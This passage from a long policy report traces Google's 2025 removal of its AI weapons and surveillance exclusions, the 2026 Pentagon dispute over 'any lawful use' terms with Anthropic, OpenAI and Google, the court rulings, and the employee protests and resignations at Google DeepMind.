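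Google's weapons item covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. One weakness of this wording is that a general-purpose model has no such principal purpose, even if an army uses it to plan attacks. Another is that it is hard to say when help becomes direct. Software that guides a missile clearly facilitates injury directly, and software that schedules a base's maintenance clearly doesn't, but Maven was somewhere in between. The 2018 wording would probably have excluded Maven if the Pentagon used the labels mainly to pick targets, but probably not if it used them mainly to watch roads.

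Google's promise to stay out of weapons did not extend to all military work. Pichai named the work that would continue: cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He wrote that Google would "actively look for more ways" to help the armed forces and keep service members and civilians safe.

Later in 2018 Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of the principles. But Google had kept the right to change them. The version of the list in *AI Principles*, on Google's website, ends with "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

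### What changed on 4 February 2025

Google published the new principles with a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The post first describes the company's yearly report on responsible AI, then its new Frontier Safety Framework, and then the change to the principles. It presents three "core tenets" (bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration) and does not mention that Google removed the list of excluded applications.

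Reporters found that out by comparing versions of the page. Bloomberg had screenshots of the old one, according to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same post.

The table compares the 2018 and 2025 wording. The phrases in the last column are from the post, except for human oversight, which is from the revised principles as reported in TweakTown's *Google backpedals on promise to not create AI for use in weapons*.

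| Subject | 2018 | From 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google "will not design or deploy" AI whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles" | Work will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles" |
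| Harms and benefits | Where there is a material risk of harm, benefits must "substantially outweigh the risks" | Google will assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | Human oversight |
| Military work | Allowed outside weapons, with five examples | AI that "supports national security", with no stated limit on the type of work |

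Four of the six rows changed less than the headlines suggested. The wording on weighing benefits against harms is almost identical. The commitment to international law is, if anything, slightly broader, since it now applies to Google's work in general and not only to technologies with an unlawful purpose. The phrase "human oversight" replaced a similar one. DeepMind (2017) had gone further, borrowing a phrase from the July letter to say that it started "from the premise that all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control".

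Most of the difference is in the rows on weapons and surveillance. Under the old principles, a proposed project had to pass every test, including that it was not a weapon and did not serve surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed those two tests, so it can now accept some projects it would have refused before. International law does not impose the same limits, since armies can lawfully own rifles, bombers and guided missiles, and no treaty bans autonomous weapons.

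### The case for removing the list

Hassabis and Manyika begin by saying that AI was a niche research topic in 2018. By 2025, they write, it had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones or the internet, with billions of people using it and countless organisations building on it. This is a serious argument against a list of excluded applications. Unlike the seller of a finished product, a company that sells a model to thousands of developers mostly cannot decide what it is for, and it may do better to judge each engagement by its likely effects.

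They add that Google no longer has to invent its own rules, because the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democratic governments have published frameworks for AI. Google bases its yearly report on one from NIST, the American standards agency. But NIST's framework is a voluntary method for managing risks and does not forbid any use, so it cannot replace a promise to refuse certain uses.

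The political part of the argument is that countries are competing for leadership in AI and democracies should win, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". Companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In an interview at a Paris summit a week later, Hassabis said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to (Axios, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He gave the example of defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI, where research might advance the defences faster than the attacks.

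The most persuasive version of the defence, which combines these points, is that Google's refusal to supply its own country prevents very little harm if good models are available to everyone, including hostile governments. Refusing may also do harm, if it leaves democracies worse defended than the states that threaten them. On this view, a flat refusal only protects Google's reputation, and a responsible company should decide case by case.

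The examples Google gave didn't require the change. The 2018 principles expressly allowed cybersecurity work for the military, and nothing on the list excluded defence against biological attacks. To justify dropping the weapons item, Hassabis and Manyika would have to argue that democracies need Google's help with weapons. Some people do believe that, and it follows fairly naturally from what the two men wrote about competition, but the argument appears in neither the post nor the interview.

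The availability of other models also supports both sides. If freely available models are nearly as good as Google's, an army that wants AI for weapons can use those and loses little when Google refuses. But this argument doesn't apply where Google's technology is better than what anyone can download, or where Google builds something to order, and its help matters most in those cases. Hassabis partly recognised this in his TIME interview, where he separated "commoditized" technology from "bespoke" work and named only cyber defence and biosecurity as plans for bespoke work.

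### The critics

Human Rights Watch (2025) called Google's move from refusing weapons work to supporting national security "stark" and expected "a race to the bottom". It warned that armed forces already use AI that relies on incomplete or faulty data and flawed calculations, which raises the risk to civilians. It also warned that such tools make it harder to hold anyone accountable for life-and-death decisions.

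These objections also apply to programs that recommend targets for an officer to approve. The July letter probably permits such programs, but Google's list might have excluded them as technology that directly facilitates injury. When Google removed the list, it took away a possible protection that the July signers had not asked for.

In 2015 Hassabis signed a letter stating that the key question was whether to start an arms race in AI weapons. In 2025 he and Manyika gave global competition as a reason to work more closely with governments. The two positions can be reconciled, because the first concerns autonomous weapons and the second concerns AI in general. But if every leading company drops its restrictions because it has rivals, the result is the kind of competition the signers warned about.

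Turner pointed out in an internal channel that the new principles did not match what Hassabis had said about them, and many colleagues expressed disappointment. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had left Google in 2023, also criticised the reversal. Employees had less effect than in 2018. Dozens of them protested against an Israeli military contract early in 2024, according to Fortune, but Israel's armed forces were still a Google customer a year later.

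Some criticism concerned the lack of any outside check. Hassabis told Axios that Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to think through the trade-offs. That may be true, but only Google knows how its committees weigh benefits and harms, and it does not publish the results. Anyone could compare a contract with the 2018 list and form a view. Two careful committees could also reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon if they disagreed about how likely a war was.

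News reports also noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before the change. The timing is at most suggestive and is not evidence of why Google acted.

### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis's best-known comment on the subject comes from the TIME interview, published on 27 April 2025, nearly three months after the change. TIME interviewed him because it had named him one of the year's 100 most influential people, and it condensed and edited the conversation.

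Perrigo asked about the sale of DeepMind, not the weapons pledge. He reminded Hassabis of the 2014 contract, said that DeepMind's technology was now on sale to armed forces, and asked whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered. He said that "we've updated things recently", partly because of greater geopolitical uncertainty, and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He said Google needed to work with governments, which also opened the way to regulated industries such as banking and health care. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he added. He said the fundamental thing had always been to weigh the benefits thoughtfully, and that they had to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". Respect for international law and human rights, he said, was "all still in there".

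Hassabis acknowledged an update but denied, within a few sentences, that it was a change of principle. He had told Axios much the same in February: "Our values and our intent has not changed."

The statement is true of the parts he named. Google's 2018 text contains the weighing test, in nearly the words he used, and the commitment to international law and human rights. The statement can also be true if "principles" means the general outlook behind a policy. Someone may sincerely believe that their values are the same and that new circumstances call for different rules. For example, a person who supports having an army only in wartime has not changed values when war breaks out.

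The claim that nothing had changed is false of the AI Principles. They had excluded weapons in a separate item that involved no weighing, and Google removed that item. Weighing had not "always" been the fundamental test for weapons either, since Google's published policy from June 2018 to February 2025 was to rule them out without it. Turner compares the announcement of the changes with the claim that nothing had changed and concludes that "both statements cannot be true", which is right as far as the published text is concerned.

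Hassabis's answer also does not address the question. A condition that DeepMind's technology will not serve military purposes rules out such uses entirely, as the weapons item does, so weighing their benefits does not satisfy it. He did not say that the condition had expired, that the parties had renegotiated it, or that sales of general cloud services did not breach it, so the public still does not know on what terms the 2014 promise ended.

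### How the weapons pledge differed from the July letter

Google's weapons pledge overlapped only partly with the letter Hassabis signed in July 2015, though critics sometimes treat the pledge's removal as a reversal of what he signed. The letter's signers asked governments to ban one class of weapon for everybody. Google's pledge covered only its own business, and it would have made sense even if Google had expected every other company to build weapons.

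The sale condition, the pledge and the July letter also covered different systems. The table shows how each applies to four examples. The second column assumes that the system came from DeepMind and that Hassabis's wording is accurate.

| System | Sale condition of 2014 | Google's weapons pledge, 2018–2025 | Ban proposed in the July letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence for an army's networks | Ruled out | Allowed | Not covered |
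| Software that labels objects in drone video | Ruled out | Unclear, depends on its main use | Not covered |
| Guidance for a missile that a person fires at a chosen target | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not covered |
| A drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Ruled out | Ruled out | Covered |

The sale condition was the broadest because it ruled out any military purpose. It would have stopped DeepMind from supplying an army with the cyber defence that Hassabis now regards as a duty. The July letter was the narrowest. It opposed only weapons that choose their targets without a person, so a company could comply fully and still make most of the weapons in a modern arsenal.

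Google could also end its pledge alone. It needed no vote, gave no notice and did not have to consult the employees whose protests had led to the pledge. A company cannot end a treaty that way, which is a good reason to want the ban that the July signers asked for. Google's freedom to change the pledge is also a reason to be careful with the word "broke". Google had said that the list might evolve, and it changed the text openly enough for reporters to notice within hours. Critics can fairly say that Google gave up a commitment it had called a concrete standard, but the change of text alone does not show that Google violated the commitment while it was in force.

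Hassabis did not withdraw his support for the July letter's aim. He told Axios that he was on record as saying "I don't think we should have lethal autonomous weapons", and added that some countries were building them, which was "just a reality". In 2018 he and DeepMind had gone further than that view by promising not to support such weapons. Google's change to its own principles did not release them from that promise.

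## The Pentagon's 2026 demand for any lawful use and the answers of Anthropic and OpenAI

Google dropped its list of excluded uses voluntarily. A year later, the Pentagon began asking all its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. OpenAI agreed, but lawyers still dispute what the terms of its agreement mean.

### The contracts of 2025 and the memo of January 2026

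On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon could therefore spend up to $800 million on the four contracts, but might spend much less.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of the lawsuits that followed, gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon cleared the company to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and officials did not treat either restriction as a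 security risk.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this general policy in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. He ordered Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. According to Defense One (2026), this meant that the use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general.

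Hegseth's main reason was speed. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the memo's prediction that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins". He set up a board that could waive any non-statutory requirement slowing AI down. He also rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful.

He gave Anthropic another reason in person on 24 February, saying that the Pentagon's suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. This argument is serious because elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to voters and courts for how they use force. A restriction could also cause trouble in an emergency. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can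 buy elsewhere, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. Parnell's legal claim is only partly right. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy huge amounts of data about Americans from brokers. Jain said that using AI to analyse this data could amount to mass surveillance, and that no law prevents it. "Any lawful use" would therefore permit something that many people would call mass surveillance, whatever the Pentagon currently intends.

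### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. Amodei (2026) set out those two on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

The first was mass domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", and that where such surveillance is legal, this is because the law has not caught up with AI. The restriction protects only Americans, and Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

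The second was fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that leave people out altogether and "automate selecting and engaging targets". He said that today's models are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards do not exist.

Anthropic accepted nearly every other use. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, and the court found that the policy permitted offensive cyber operations. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". Neither exception would stop Claude from proposing targets for an officer to approve.

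Amodei defines the weapons in almost the same way as the July letter, but he objects to them for a different reason. The July signers feared an arms race and the spread of cheap weapons, a danger that better technology makes worse. Amodei objected that the technology was not good enough yet. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. If Amodei had signed the 2018 pledge, that work would probably have broken his promise not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons.

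Anthropic's restrictions were also hard to enforce. They existed only in the contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February, more than four months before the deadline in his memo. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

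On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. No American company had received the designation before.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, and Microsoft also backed the company.

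In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could do neither because it has no access to a deployed model, which does not change. Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here." She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

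The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a risk.

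The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how plausible the danger was. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model does not fully answer Katsas, because a company could train its next model to refuse certain military tasks. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Michael did not explain why those tests would miss such a change.

Both cases remained open in the autumn. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree, because since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major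 cases. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still pending in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the government-wide ban and the wider boycott are void, but the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work.

Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy only from companies that agree to allow any lawful use, so neither lawsuit will decide whether the Pentagon may insist on that term.

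### OpenAI from a ban to a classified agreement

OpenAI once had a broader restriction than Anthropic's. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to improve defences against drones. The July letter would have permitted this work because it opposed only offensive weapons. The Pentagon contract followed in 2025.

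OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's designation. Lawfare reports that the parties negotiated it in a few days and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It said the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

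The contract is less strict than the red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a clause that lets the Pentagon use the company's system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the main difference between the two companies is that Anthropic wanted to exclude the two uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI's contract permits them if law and policy do.

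OpenAI relies more on technology. It provides the model only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own safety systems, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses. This prevents a weapon from carrying OpenAI's model on board, but a drone could still receive its targets over a network from a model in a data centre, and the classifiers would have to catch that. It is also unclear what OpenAI could do if the classifiers detected a lawful use that crossed a red line.

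| | July letter | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Governments should ban offensive ones beyond meaningful human control | No use in fully autonomous weapons at present, even if lawful | No independent direction of them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Not covered | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information |
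| Other military work | Not covered | Nearly all accepted | All lawful purposes |
| Company's means of checking | Not applicable | None | Cloud-only deployment and classifiers |

### Whether OpenAI's limits bind the Pentagon

OpenAI says the contract locks in today's law and policy on autonomous weapons, so a later, looser rule would not apply. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) reply that this appears to be wrong. On their reading of the published clause and of 150 years of Supreme Court precedent, "lawful" means whatever is lawful at the time of use.

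President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. If Howard and Versweyveld are right, the Pentagon can loosen OpenAI's restriction by editing its own policy.

Even if OpenAI is right, its contract would not meet the July letter's standard, because the 2023 version of the directive allows some weapons that the letter's signers wanted governments to ban.

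Lawyers have also criticised the surveillance terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the wording "weasel words" and asks what "unconstrained" monitoring means and who decides. OpenAI soon revised the surveillance language. Some critics thought the new text was much better, while others still saw large loopholes. The Pentagon also promised that the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's tools without a new agreement, but the public might not learn of one.

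This disagreement is unlikely to end soon, because neither company has published its full contract, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what type of contract it signed. A Lawfare article argues that the exact wording matters less than the starting point of the negotiation, because once that starting point is any lawful use, a company has to justify every limit it wants.

### Signatures and conduct

Signing the January letter did not predict which of the two companies would be more cautious. Two of OpenAI's founders, Musk and Sutskever, signed it, and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused them, and FLI's list of prominent signers includes none of its leaders.

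Neither signer was at OpenAI when it made the agreement, which weakens the comparison. Musk had left its board eight years earlier, and Sutskever had left the company 21 months earlier. Sutskever still worked there when OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, but no public evidence shows that he had a say in the decision. The January 2015 letter also set no limits on military contracts, so it is the wrong standard for judging them. Of the two founders, only Musk is known to have signed the July 2015 letter.

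Amodei is not known to have signed, but he helped Open Philanthropy assess applications for the 2015 safety grants, which suggests he was interested in AI safety.

If signatures had no connection with conduct and exactly one of the two companies was going to refuse, there was a 50% chance that it would be the company without known signers. Two cases are therefore too few to show that signers' companies behave worse, or that signatures are useless as a guide. They can only disprove a sweeping claim, such as the claim that a company will resist military pressure only if its leaders signed.

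A company's written policy was not a reliable guide to its later conduct either. Anthropic kept its two restrictions at the risk of losing billions of dollars in revenue, while OpenAI had removed a much broader restriction two years before the Pentagon demanded that suppliers accept any lawful use.

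## Google's classified Pentagon contract of 2026

Google accepted the Pentagon's terms two months after OpenAI did. It amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini, Google's main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the Pentagon already used Gemini on unclassified systems under the original contract.

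Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, promised in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Legg and Hassabis made the same promise, and Hassabis was still the company's chief executive in April 2026.

### The reported terms

The text of the amendment is not public. Almost everything known about its wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters, whose report The Jerusalem Post carried, could not verify that account. The evidence for the agreement itself is much stronger. A Pentagon official and a Google spokesperson confirmed it to Bloomberg, and on 1 May the department named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

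The broadest clause permits use for "any lawful government purpose." Armed forces use classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, so the clause covers uses that directly affect whom they kill.

In another clause, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause includes the words "including target selection" after "autonomous weapons", so it also covers a model that only proposes targets, which the July letter probably doesn't.

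The clause is also much weaker. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says that "should not" means such uses would be unwelcome but not a breach of contract. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports his view and an objection from Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, who points out that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons also uses the word "appropriate". Even if the clause had read "shall not", it could have allowed weapons that the signers of the July 2015 letter wanted governments to ban.

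Google also accepted that it has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. If an officer used Gemini lawfully but in a way Google had called undesirable, Google could complain but could not stop it. It is not known whether Google could end the contract.

Finally, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Bullock takes this to mean that Google must remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. Bullock agreed that Google's agreement looked more permissive but warned that less of OpenAI's contract is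 public and that the unseen parts might undermine the company's assurances.

Google's spokesperson stressed that the Pentagon would get access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. On its public cloud, Google could scan those requests for forbidden uses. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind scientist who resigned over the contract, doubts that the Pentagon's access works that way. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the Pentagon's isolated system and receives nothing back from them. If he is right, one can infer little from the term "API access" about how much Google can supervise.

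### Whether the contract excludes autonomous weapons

Press accounts contradict each other on whether the agreement excluded autonomous weapons. Common Dreams, citing Reuters, reported that it did not let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "the development of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described the agreement as having no exclusion for such weapons.

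The two accounts probably rest on the same sentence of the contract. Common Dreams treats "should not be used for" as a prohibition, while The Next Web disregards it. If The Information quoted the clause correctly, The Next Web describes its legal effect more accurately. Common Dreams also wrote "development", although the quoted clause is about use. The non-binding wording may still be useful in practice, since a member of Congress could quote it to an official who ignored it.

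Google's public position has the same qualification as the contract. A spokesperson told Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026) that Google remained committed to a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This leaves Google free to work on any autonomous weapons whose oversight the Pentagon considers appropriate.

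### The letter, the union and the resignations

On the day Google signed, more than 600 of its employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse the contract. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. News of the letter broke shortly after noon in Washington, so Pichai had at most a few hours to consider it.

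The employees named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as examples of what they feared, but asked Google to reject all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The demand was this broad because a company cannot enforce a narrow restriction on work it isn't allowed to see. It goes well beyond the July letter and the 2018 pledge, under which a company could still translate secret documents.

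Google did not announce the agreement to its staff. Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night from a group chat. The next day Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and a panellist at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, answered employees' concerns and defended the work, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, but a Google DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the memo never explicitly acknowledged the contract. By early May about a thousand people had signed the employees' letter.

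Nolan (2026) reported on 5 May, in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that some of Google DeepMind's London staff had asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge it had removed in 2025, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The union said 98 per cent of voters had backed the bid, but only its own members at the company had voted.

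On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The dispute was still unresolved at the start of December, when Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that about 1,200 London employees would soon vote and that management considered only pay, hours and holiday proper subjects for bargaining. If management's position prevails, staff could win the vote and still have no right to negotiate over military contracts.

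Three people are known to have resigned over Google's military work since April:

- Turner left on 9 June, without another job.
- René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android, also announced his departure in June. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, took the title from his explanation.
- Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on making power grids more efficient, stopped work in late April by using sick leave and holiday, and resigned formally on 20 October.

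Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori objected to Google's work for Israel as well as for the United States. She had begun urging colleagues to act on the Israeli contract in August 2025, but the Pentagon agreement finally led her to resign.

Liguori also won a concession on Google's employment contracts, which barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that in early November, after Liguori had defied the clause, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce it against former employees who criticise Google.

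### Why the protest of 2018 succeeded and this one did not

In 2018 employees who objected to Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, got most of what they wanted. Google let the contract expire and adopted its weapons pledge. Employees who objected to the 2026 contract have not secured any changes to it.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work at issue | Software that labels objects in drone video | Gemini, for any lawful government purpose |
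| Signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600 at the signing, about 1,000 a week later |
| Resignations | Several | Three known by name |
| Google's response | Let the contract expire and published a weapons pledge | Kept the contract |

Current and former employees said that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had also made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff also knew less in 2026, and some had never heard of the letter.

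The explanation about layoffs fits Google as a whole better than Google DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that Google DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers, who are hard to replace. Its staff may have had considerable power that they didn't use. Turner thought a handful of senior people threatening to leave would have swayed Pichai more than a hundred ordinary engineers would.

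Google's competitors probably made a bigger difference. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to any lawful use, and the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused. Google could therefore cite Anthropic as a recent example when telling its employees that refusing was dangerous for the business. Google had suffered nothing comparable when it gave up Maven in 2018.

The 2026 amendment also differs from the Maven contract in that it covers a general product, and no specific use of it is public. Maven had one known purpose, which employees could describe and condemn, and an end date when Google could quietly leave.

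### The drone contest

Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest eleven weeks before it signed the classified agreement. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company submitted an entry to the $100 million contest for technology to control autonomous drone swarms by voice, was among the successful entrants, and told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing.

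Google's withdrawal is well supported. Bloomberg spoke to people briefed on the matter, and Google did not deny leaving. The reason is less certain. Bloomberg's reporters saw records that mention an internal ethics review before the decision, but Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective". The other published accounts repeat Bloomberg's findings, so they add no independent support.

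It is therefore reasonable to accept that a review took place, and it likely influenced the decision, but its conclusions are unknown. Both explanations may be true, since a company can decide that a project is not worth its staff's time partly because many of them would hate it.

The 2018 pledge would have covered control software for swarms that choose and attack people by themselves. If Google had not withdrawn, Google DeepMind and its founders would have faced a much clearer conflict with their promise than they do now.

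### Turner's case that staying breaks the 2018 pledge

Turner makes his case in a short article and, at greater length, in an essay of 15 July (Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). He begins by noting that Hassabis, Legg, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Google DeepMind as an organisation all promised not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody disputes that they made this pledge, which contains no exception for an employer's contracts.

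Turner's next premise is that the Pentagon wants such weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman denied this in February, but its policy permits them, and the department was offering $100 million for better control of autonomous swarms. The premise is sound if "wants" means that the Pentagon is working towards these weapons, but too strong if it means that the Pentagon has decided to put Gemini in one.

Turner then argues that Google has given up the power to prevent that use. The reported clauses support him because they make the restriction only advisory, give Google no veto, and require it to help change the filters. This premise is as reliable as The Information's account of the contract's text.

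He adds that people who stay at Google DeepMind keep improving the model that the Pentagon receives. That was plainly true of Dean, a leader of the Gemini project, and of Hassabis, the chief executive. It is less obviously true of signers whose research has little to do with Gemini.

The last step is the disputed one. Turner holds that supplying a capable model to a buyer who wants autonomous weapons, after giving up any means of stopping the buyer, amounts to supporting those weapons. Google may never learn how the Pentagon uses Gemini, but he argues that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". He states his conclusion a little more cautiously, writing that the contract and the 2025 change of principles "appear to violate" the pledge. He sees three honest options for a signer: explain publicly how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and why, or quit.

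### Three replies to Turner

One reply is that a general-purpose model is not a weapon. A power company that supplies an arms factory isn't usually considered a supporter of the factory's weapons, and Gemini can write a supply schedule as easily as a target list. If "support" is read narrowly, as knowingly helping with a particular weapon, no public evidence shows that Google or any signer has broken the pledge.

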